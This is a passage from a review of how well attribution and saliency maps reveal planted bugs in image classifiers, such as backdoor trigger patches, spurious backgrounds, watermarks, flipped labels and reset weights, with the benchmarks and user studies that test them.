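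Grad-CAM may have scored poorly only because it works on the coarse grid of an inner layer, while most of its competitors score individual pixels at the input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, argue that a comparison is fair only if all methods work at the same layer. When they compared methods this way, the differences between some of them effectively vanished. They also found that smoothing a map after computing it made some methods much better at localisation.

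### Signs and outputs

A ranking can also depend on whether the scores keep their signs and whether they explain the logit or the probability, two choices that Yang and colleagues warn about.

The yellow square shows why signs matter. Yellow consists of red and green light without blue, so adding a little blue to a pixel in the square would make it less yellow. That could lower the score for "tench", in which case the derivative for blue would be negative. Sorting the signed scores from high to low would then put this part of the trigger at the bottom of the list, while sorting by absolute value would put it at the top.

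Absolute values can also give a high rank to parts of the image that did not help produce the wrong label. A wheel of the harvester, for example, may have a large negative score because it counts against "tench", and taking the absolute value can place it near or above the trigger. Dropping the signs can therefore help a method whose signs mostly reflect colour and hurt one whose signs distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. If a comparison keeps the signs for some methods and drops them for others, its results depend on that choice as well as on the methods.

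The effect of the output follows from the softmax formula. The derivative of the probability of class k is

∂pₖ/∂xᵢ = pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ ( ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ )

so a pixel scores highly only if it raises the logit of class k more than the logits of the other classes. Imagine a network with just two classes, "tench" and "harvester". A pixel in the hay has a derivative of 2 for both logits. A pixel in the yellow square has a derivative of 1 for "tench" and −1 for "harvester". A map for the "tench" logit gives the hay 2 and the square 1, and so points to the hay. A map for the "tench" probability gives the hay 0 and the square 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "tench", and so points to the square.

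Both maps are correct. The logit map shows what raises the score for "tench", and the probability map shows what favours "tench" over "harvester". The probability map seems better suited to explaining why the network labelled a harvester as a tench. Either choice may help some methods more than others, so Yang and colleagues chose a common set-up before comparing the nine methods.

### Where the tests conflict and where they agree

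| Test | Networks and triggers | Score | Settings | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | ResNet-50 and VGG-19; four 64 × 64 patches in random places | Correlation with the mask | Library implementations; signs kept for most gradient-based methods | Occlusion |
| Lin and colleagues | VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet; patches of varied size, place, colour, shape and texture | Overlap of rectangles; effect of a repair | Default parameters; fixed threshold; absolute values for some methods | Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion by overlap; LIME by recovering rate |
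| Ya and colleagues | ResNet-18; small squares and compass patterns, in the corner or random places | Overlap of pixels | As many pixels as the trigger has; absolute values throughout | LIME, then occlusion |
| Yang and colleagues | Visible and invisible triggers | Effect of replacing the top k per cent of pixels | Common treatment of signs and outputs | Gradient and path methods, ahead of Grad-CAM |

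The results conflict most sharply on occlusion. Casper et al. and Lin et al. both placed a patch about 60 pixels on each side at random positions on photographs given to a ResNet-50. Occlusion ranked first in Casper et al.'s test but last in Lin et al.'s, with an overlap of 0.11.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since correlation uses every shade in the map, while the rectangle depends on where an edge detector finds edges. The size and step of the covering window may matter too. A window much smaller than the trigger hides only part of it, and the visible part can be enough to keep the wrong label. Lin and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that other settings might have given better results. Applying both scores to the same occlusion maps would show how much of the gap is due to scoring.

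BackX can't settle the matter because Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Their results for gradient-based methods are compatible with those of Casper and colleagues, since a method can perform better than Grad-CAM but worse than an edge detector.

Grad-CAM was consistently poor at outlining small patches across the tests. It had the lowest average overlap on the networks of Lin and colleagues, ranked last under the changed rule of Ya and colleagues, and usually scored below gradient and path methods in BackX. The difference in layers makes these results weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than they seem, but anyone who uses it at its usual layer will still get a coarse map.

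The verdict also depends on which method attribution is compared with. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) compare conventional attribution with a technique that links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that their technique reveals patch-based shortcuts that conventional methods miss. It has the advantage of using the training images, which contain the cause of a poisoned association.

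### Is the trigger mask the right answer?

All of these comparisons assume that the network responds to the whole planted trigger, which Ya and colleagues doubt. A network may have learned only part of a patch, such as the upper left corner of the yellow square. A map that marks just this corner would then be correct but would overlap little with the mask.

The researchers also found that patterns other than the planted one can set off the backdoor. They ran an automatic search 1,000 times for small patterns that make the network assign any photograph to the target class. On CIFAR-10, only 42 per cent of the patterns that worked had an overlap of more than 0.3 with the planted trigger, and two other search techniques gave 19 and 10 per cent. On GTSRB, the figures were between 83 and 90 per cent, though with a lower threshold of 0.18. When the researchers used three of the patterns they had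 found as triggers on CIFAR-10, LIME's overlap fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.07 and 0.31.

In a photograph with the planted trigger, the cause of the changed label must still lie inside the mask, even if other patterns would have worked elsewhere. These results therefore don't show that the mask is wrong for such a photograph. The low scores on the found patterns are also hard to interpret, because a search program produced their masks, which may include pixels that the network ignores.

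Ya and colleagues propose a different way to train the network. In each round, a search finds the strongest rival trigger, and training then teaches the network to ignore it. The network minimises the sum of three losses:

L(clean photograph, true label) + L(photograph with planted trigger, target class) + L(photograph with rival trigger, true label)

After this training, every working pattern that the original search found on CIFAR-10 overlapped the planted trigger by more than 0.3. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 92 to 78 per cent. The best methods still ranked in the same order, with LIME first, occlusion second and feature ablation third. In these experiments, the rival triggers affected the ranking much less than the scoring rule did.

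The remedy also does not solve the problem of the partly learned patch. A rival trigger may share at most 5 per cent of the planted trigger's pixels, so it cannot share any with a 3 × 3 square. Training therefore never discourages the network from relying on one corner of the square.

Lin and colleagues found direct evidence that a network can respond to a fragment of the trigger. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered almost the whole trigger, but the sliver outside it still caused the wrong label after the repair. Their recovering rate avoids some of the difficulty with the mask because it depends on whether the repair changes the label, not on how much of the patch the map marks. BackX applies the same test to a fixed number of pixels. If the network needs the upper left corner of the square, a map that ranks this corner first gets full credit.

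Replacement works less well when any one of several parts of the trigger is enough to produce the target class. Suppose each of the four corners of the square can produce "tench" by itself. A map that marks one corner is marking a real cause, but replacing that corner doesn't change the prediction while the other three remain. The map therefore scores no better than one that marks the hay. A researcher can check for this by stamping pieces of the trigger onto clean photographs and recording which pieces produce the target class.

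## Do attribution maps reveal other planted bugs?

Attribution maps suit bugs such as a patch, which has a definite place in the photograph, but many other bugs have no such place. Adebayo and colleagues planted four kinds of bug and found that maps clearly reflected only one, a background that revealed the label. Even then, people who saw the maps did not firmly reject the network.

The researchers classify bugs by where they enter. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise a loss L(X, Y; θ) over training inputs X and labels Y, and the network then computes f_θ(x) for a new input x. A fault can be in any of these parts:

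| Source of the bug | What the researchers planted | Another example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (X or Y) | Misleading backgrounds; flipped labels | – |
| Model (θ) | Weights reset to random values | A layer accidentally frozen during training |
| Input at test time (x) | Pictures of a kind the network never trained on | Preprocessing that differs from that used in training |

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

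For the first bug, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97 per cent of skies and bamboo forests correctly even without an animal in the picture.

They compared maps from 15 methods with a mask of the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two pictures look. For two matching windows u and v of the pictures,

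SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ( (μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂) )

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. Two windows that are both black also score 1, because only the constants remain.

The strict version of the correct answer was white on the background and black on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. The relaxed version multiplied this mask by the method's own map of the background without the animal:

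relaxed answer = mask × E

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this relaxed answer. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the photograph, had the highest relaxed score, 0.98, but a strict score of only 0.075. Its maps are probably dark almost everywhere, so they match a dark relaxed answer but not a white mask.

The relaxed test is lenient because it compares each method largely with itself. An edge detector would draw the same bamboo stalks with or without the dog, so it would match its own relaxed answer almost perfectly outside the dog. If the dog filled a quarter of the photograph, the edge detector would score about 0.75 or more without using the network. The test can penalise a method for marking the animal, but it can't show that the network caused the marks on the background. The researchers calibrated the scores only against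 random noise, which scored almost zero. It would be more informative to compare them with scores from a network that had not learned the backgrounds.

### The same watermark with and without a meaning

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Feature salience*, using photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In a second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. A third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photographs where the watermark no longer predicted the label.

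The researchers divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average score across the whole photograph. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of which set the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative or useless in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The watermark's scores were highest in networks trained without watermarks, and the maps resembled the output of an edge filter.

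A bright watermark in an attribution map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the watermark. The result covers five methods, all of which use a backward pass, and the shortcut was only moderately useful. The difference might have been larger if the network had depended completely on the watermark.

The maps did better in two other tests. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On marked images, the highest point of the map fell inside the 5 × 5 square 96 per cent of the time for the input gradient and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. It rarely fell there in a network that had not learned the shortcut. However, a small square in a fixed corner is about the easiest case possible. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), the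 researchers put watermarks on varying shares of zebra photographs and combined the maps of many images. When a quarter of the photographs were marked, the watermark ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 image segments, although accuracy had changed by only 3.6 per cent. Combined maps may therefore show a weak shortcut before it has much effect on accuracy.

### Alterations that a network has to use

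Another weakness of Adebayo and colleagues' background test is that the network might use the animals as well as the background. Its 97 per cent accuracy shows only that the background was enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. So a map that marks both the background and the animals could be correct.

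In one experiment, researchers set up the data so that an accurate network would almost certainly be using the feature they planted. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, otherwise swapping it. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. The researchers then altered a known region of every photograph whose new label was positive and left the other photographs unchanged. A network could then exceed 50 per cent accuracy only by using the alteration or by luck, and the chance of classifying 95 per cent of 200 test photographs correctly by luck is below one in 10⁴³.

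The correct map has all of its scores inside the region R that the alteration can affect, so the researchers measure

Attr = Σ_{i in R} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

which should be close to 1. R covers every place where the alteration might appear, since a network can also draw conclusions from its absence.

They used five alterations: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, and a watermark such as "IMG1234". They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 per cent of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They then tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. No method consistently put nearly all of its scores in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its scores in regions that filled 40 per cent of the photograph, where a random map would have put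 40 per cent.

Attr is low for maps that spread faint attribution across the whole photograph. If the region fills 5 per cent of the photograph and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, Attr is only 34 per cent, though a viewer would see the region at once. This faint background can't explain why the results differed so much between alterations, or why maps usually marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the label.

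To compare faint and obvious alterations, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks on images altered at five levels of visibility. Watermark text, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels high, and the share of noisy pixels from 2 to 10 per cent. In their plots, SHAP marked watermarks better as they became more visible, while the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. SHAP on watermarks was the most successful combination, but it worked worst on faint watermarks, which people are also most likely to overlook.

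The researchers also raised r, which made the birds themselves informative again. Under the Shapley rule, the alteration's share of the credit in a near-perfect network should be at least 1.5 − r, or 0.9 when r = 0.6. SHAP's score for watermarks correctly fell as r rose, but its scores for the other alterations did not follow this pattern.

### Wrong labels

For the second bug, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in the birds-and-dogs data. For photographs with a flipped label, they compared this network's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so a user could hardly tell from a map that a label was wrong.

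There is a simple reason to expect this. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so

∂p(dog)/∂xᵢ = −∂p(bird)/∂xᵢ

and the maps for "dog" and "bird" are identical once a method takes absolute values. A network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still be looking at the bird.

The test may also have made failure too likely. The network's training accuracy was about 93 per cent. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have learned only about a third of them, and for the rest there was no wrong association for a map to reveal.

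Wrong labels do leave traces elsewhere. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for them in the gradients that individual training examples produce in the trained network. On CIFAR-10, their method estimated the rate of wrong labels at 54 to 96 per cent of its true value, while estimates from predictions or feature margins reached at most 6 per cent of it.

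### Reset weights

For the third bug, Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights of a VGG-16 network to random values, layer by layer from the top down. The maps from guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were reset, although the network could no longer classify anything. These methods keep mainly positive contributions, so the upper layers have almost no effect on the map.

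Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a similar check on newer networks, including two vision transformers. They reset ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. On the smaller transformer, the change was 0.83 for the input gradient, 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.69 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps changed least on all eight networks. The five methods tested did not include guided backpropagation, so this doesn't contradict the older result. New methods can also be insensitive. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP maps made before and after resetting the last three layers of a VGG-16.

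The choice of similarity score can hide a change in an attribution map. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map from a small transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its counterpart after a full reset of the model, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight.

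A large change in the map is also useful only to someone who has the earlier map. Someone who has only the damaged network must judge whether a single noisy map is noisier than normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The last bug was a mismatch between the input and the training data. The researchers took small pictures of clothing and computed maps with a network trained on clothing, then with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The SSIM between the clothing network's map and the others was between 0.57 and 0.70 for the input gradient, and between 0.87 and 0.93 for VarGrad. The rank correlation for the input gradient was close to zero, so the maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Yet a person sees the outline of a shirt in both the clothing network's map and the digit network's map, and has no reason to suspect that one of the networks was trained only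 on digits.

### What the testers did with the maps

The 54 people who played quality testers came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. They rated a normal dog-breed classifier and four faulty ones. In one faulty network, each of ten breeds had its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles. The test photographs had these backgrounds too, so the predictions probably gave little cause for suspicion. The average ratings, where 5 means "definitely" ready for sale, were:

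| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

The maps from the first two methods seem to have helped, since ratings of the faulty network fell by more than 1.5 points, though some participants still recommended it. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. For all three methods, most participants said the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but many did not consider this reason enough to reject the network outright.

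Participants rejected the other faulty networks much more firmly. The median rating was 1 or 2 for a network trained on completely random labels, a cruder fault than the 10 per cent of flipped labels in the experiment above. They mostly cited its wrong predictions as their reason, and did the same for the network with a reset top layer and when a network was shown unfamiliar breeds. Most people can tell a pug from a beagle, but Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a field they do not know. The study also had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show how much the maps added.

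### Which bugs have a place to show

An attribution map can reveal a bug only if the bug changes which parts of the image the network uses. Reliance on a background, watermark or hospital tag is such a bug. Flipped labels on bird photos change the class the network predicts, but it may still base that prediction on the bird. A damaged or frozen layer affects the processing of every pixel, and wrong preprocessing alters the whole image, so there is no particular region for a map to highlight in either case.

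The viewer must also recognise that the model should not be relying on the highlighted area. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the background test assumed the misleading signal was already known. Even with a perfect map, a viewer can miss a bug that overlaps the object. In Zhou and colleagues' photographs with a dimmed centre, the correct map highlights the middle of the picture, where the bird usually is.

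## Can a map warn someone who does not know what the bug is?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers knew which part of the picture to check, but an engineer who receives a finished network does not. She may see a bright spot in a map and not know whether the network relies on it, or she may have only images that lack the misleading feature. Julius Adebayo and three co-authors studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They concluded that maps can confirm that a network relies on a visible feature the user already suspects, but don't reliably reveal one she has not thought of.

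### A hospital tag on hand radiographs

Their main example is a network that sorts radiographs of children's hands into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty. To plant a bug, the researchers pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the training images of the pre-puberty group. They also planted two other spurious signals, vertical stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee radiographs and photographs of ten dog breeds.

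They then had to check that a network really used the tag. For a signal c that goes with class j, they defined the spurious score as

score = P( label of (x with c added) = j, given that the label of x alone is not j )

They took radiographs that the network did not label "pre-puberty", added the tag and used the share that changed to "pre-puberty" as a score. They classed the network as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal only if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The comparison therefore leaves out networks that rely on the tag a little, which may be more common in practice.

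The researchers computed maps for both kinds of network and compared them using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the background test. They used three measures:

- The detection measure compares a spurious network's map of a tagged radiograph with the tag's mask. A high value means that the map shows a tag the user already knows about.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious network's map of a clean radiograph with a normal network's map of the same radiograph. Here a high value is bad, because an engineer with only clean images would see nothing unusual.
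- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of a tagged radiograph. If they look alike, the engineer would suspect the normal network too. A variant compares the normal network's map directly with the mask.

The results for the hand radiographs were:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
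| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

### False alarms

Guided backpropagation showed a known tag best, with a score of 0.81, but its maps also scored 0.61 against the mask when the network ignored the tag. An engineer who sees only one network can't tell from its map whether the network uses the tag or ignores it.

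The difference between the two scores measures how much the map depends on what the network learned. Depending on the method, it was 0.09 to 0.21 for the hand radiographs and 0.01 to 0.13 for the knees. For the dogs it was at most 0.07, and it was negative for the input gradient, because maps from normal networks matched the tag's mask slightly better (0.76) than maps from networks that relied on the tag (0.71).

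These figures have the same weakness as the background test, because matching dark areas also raises SSIM. If the tag filled 5 per cent of the radiograph, a black map would score about 0.9 without showing the tag. A score of 0.61 therefore does not prove that the map marked the tag.

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues supports the same conclusion without using SSIM. They also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The photographs looked the same, and networks retrained on the new code were about as accurate as before. But with GradientSHAP and one version of LRP, the watermarked area scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Deconvolution and another version of LRP still scored the area higher when the watermark was present. For some methods, then, whether a watermark stands out can depend on an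 arbitrary choice about how to store the image.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs in one training set, so brightness helped to predict the label. Networks trained on this set relied so heavily on brightness that their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on photographs where it no longer predicted the label. But with four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to the lightness channel depended mostly on how bright the test photograph was, and was about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

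The harm from a false alarm depends on what the engineer does next. If she tests the suspected tag by pasting it onto clean images, she loses only a few minutes. The harm is greater if she rejects a sound network because of the map, or if the suspected feature is hard to add to a picture.

### A blurred background

The methods did much worse when the misleading signal was a blurred background. On the hand radiographs, the detection measure fell to about 0.2 for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and to 0.13 for guided backpropagation.

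The size of the failure is uncertain, partly because SSIM may exaggerate the drop. A mostly dark map matches the mask of a small tag well, but it matches the correct map for a blurred background poorly because that map is bright over a large area. The appendix also has a second set of scores for what seems to be the same comparison under another name, in which the methods score between 0.49 and 0.92 for blur.

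### Would two normal networks differ as much?

When none of the engineer's images contains the tag, the map can't point to it, just as Grad-CAM could not reveal a patch that was missing from the test photograph of Bacha and George. The engineer can then detect the bug from the maps only if it noticeably changes the maps of clean images. The cause-for-concern measure tests for such a change.

Adebayo and his co-authors conclude that the maps don't warn someone who doesn't know what the bug is, but their numbers don't clearly support this. They describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The input gradient scored 0.37, which is weak similarity, so the spurious and normal networks produced quite different maps of the same clean radiograph. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, came close to high similarity.

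A difference is a warning only if it is larger than the usual difference between two normal networks. The researchers trained five networks for each condition from different random starts, so they could have compared the normal ones with each other, but they report only averages over the five.

Other experiments suggest that the maps of normal networks differ at least as much. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50 networks without planted bugs on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The average SSIM between their maps was 0.16 for the input gradient and 0.27 for integrated gradients. It was 0.87 for Grad-CAM, but this mostly reflects the smooth, blocky look of Grad-CAM maps. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was only 0.11.

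Radiographs give a similar result. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same network design twice on chest radiographs, from different random initializations. The SSIM between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. On the hand radiographs, the SmoothGrad maps of a spurious and a normal network were more similar than this, with an SSIM of 0.39.

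SSIM depends on the images and on how the researchers scale the maps, so the exact gap between 0.39 and 0.27 means little. But the comparison removes the reason to treat 0.37 as a warning. The 0.37 is also not good evidence that the bug left no trace, because the variation between normal networks could hide a small effect.

Choosing a more stable method doesn't necessarily help. The most repeatable method in the test by Arun and colleagues was XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image. Its maps from two separately trained networks had an SSIM of 0.64 on one dataset and 0.84 on the other. But XRAI failed another of their tests because its maps changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. To give a useful warning, maps must vary little between normal networks and change a lot when there is a bug.

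### Twenty-four unusual networks

Denain and Steinhardt built this comparison into their test. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starts, and collected 24 anomalous ones of seven types. For an image x, let z be the map from the network under test and z₁, …, z₁₂ the maps from the normal networks. The anomaly score is

A = average of d(z, zᵢ) / average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of normal networks

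where d is a measure of visual distance that uses the inner layers of another trained network. A score near 1 means that the map differs from the normal maps about as much as they differ from each other. The researchers averaged A over 50 ordinary test photographs, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

They tested four attribution methods and caricatures, which are synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer responds to in a photograph. The table gives the number of networks that each method detected:

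| Type of anomaly | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on photographs with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to resist adversarial changes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training photographs | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
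| Trained on photographs with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected nearly all the networks in the first three rows, but most of these would have been easy to spot without maps. For example, the networks trained on noisy photographs classified at most 40 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The lower rows matter more because most of those networks had nearly normal accuracy. No attribution method did well on both backdoors and printed class numbers, and none detected a missing class, even though the network misclassified every photograph of that class.

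Some of the detections may also be luck. A thirteenth normal network put through the same test would have about a one in 13 chance of getting the highest score, so one detection among six backdoored networks, as with integrated gradients, is weak evidence. The results also depend on how distance is calculated. Guided backpropagation caught four backdoors with the original distance, but one and five when the researchers calculated the distance with two other networks. The result for integrated gradients on printed class numbers was more consistent, at four out of four with all three distances.

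Denain and Steinhardt meant the test to be easy, so that a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. Their normal networks were unusually similar, which makes an anomaly easier to detect, and half of the backdoors involved 30 to 50 per cent of the training photographs, far more than in the test by Casper and colleagues. An engineer checking a network is also unlikely to have a dozen normal copies to compare it with.

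### Finding the affected images

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score could identify the images on which a network misbehaves. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 that triggered the anomaly, and calculated how often a random triggering image had a higher score than a random normal one. The rate expected by chance is 0.5. For backdoors, the rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 across the four attribution methods.

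Lin and colleagues used a different test, which measured how well a map located the trigger within a photograph, and their best method had an average overlap of only 0.52 with it. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether maps could show which photographs contained a trigger, so a map could score perfectly without marking the trigger, as long as it looked unlike the normal maps. They also point out that Lin and colleagues used more sophisticated backdoors, which may have contributed to the much weaker result.

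The predicted label probably helped as well, because each map explained the label its own network predicted. For a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square, the backdoored network's map would explain "tench" and the normal networks' maps would explain "harvester". The maps could differ for that reason alone, and comparing the labels would reveal the same photographs without any maps. Caricatures don't depend on the label, and they did much worse on backdoors, with scores from 0.37 to 0.93 depending on the layer.

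A changed label can't be the whole explanation. A network trained without any pictures of backpacks must also label them as something else, yet the attribution methods scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on photographs of backpacks. Perhaps the network labeled the backpack as a similar object and used the same part of the picture to do so.

The results for printed class numbers were mixed. Integrated gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 when 10 to 50 per cent of the training photographs had the number printed on them, but 0.42 when all of them did. Grad-CAM stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 throughout. Denain and Steinhardt note that in practice the engineer would have to anticipate which inputs cause failures, and that this is much harder than recognising them in a mixed set.

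### What 200 people did with a warning

Similarity scores can't show whether people would notice a problem, so *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* also includes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. As in the earlier study with 54 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

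Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature that the user has named and illustrated with examples, such as a tag. Training-example rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
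|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants shown SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not they had been warned. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. They had an advantage because a concept score gives direct information about a named feature, while someone using a map has to work out what the bright area means.

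The maps did make people who had no warning somewhat more cautious about the spurious network, but not enough to stop them from considering it for use. In this group, people who saw only predictions gave both networks a 4, while people with SmoothGrad gave the normal network a 4 and the spurious one a 3. The difference for the spurious network was statistically significant. Among people who had a warning, the difference was not significant.

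### Catching individual mistakes

Maps might still help people notice when a particular prediction is wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this with 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial, with tiny changes that made the network fail.

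| Extra help | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the network's score for a class. For dogs, it made people significantly less accurate than no extra help. The heat map made without the classifier came from a program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph, and it played the same role as the edge detector in the trigger tests. Grad-CAM did barely better than this heat map on ImageNet and slightly worse on dogs.

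In one analysis, people were more accurate with heat maps, but a heat map made without the classifier brought a similar gain. The researchers left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The network alone, with a confidence threshold, was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw its confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8 per cent. The heat map made without the classifier may have helped by drawing people's attention to the main object, which would not require any information about the network.

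Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. On adversarial photographs of dogs, people shown any kind of visual explanation tended to accept more wrong labels than people shown only the model's confidence. A map that marks the dog's body gives no reason to doubt the breed label, and may even make it seem justified.

They also checked whether maps that located the object more accurately led to better decisions. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.22, so there was little or no relationship. This check compared the maps with a box around the object, not a trigger mask, but the result is still a reason for caution about the benchmarks above, because a method could improve its overlap with a trigger without making its users any better at finding bugs.

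Newer studies reach similar conclusions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one in which participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, some with the help of maps. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the classifier. This group predicted its decisions less well than people who had no maps, so a misleading map can be worse than no map.

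*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. Participants solved logic puzzles and could revise their answers twice, once after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing either an occlusion map or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. Someone looking for a bug therefore risks becoming more confident after seeing an explanation without becoming more accurate.

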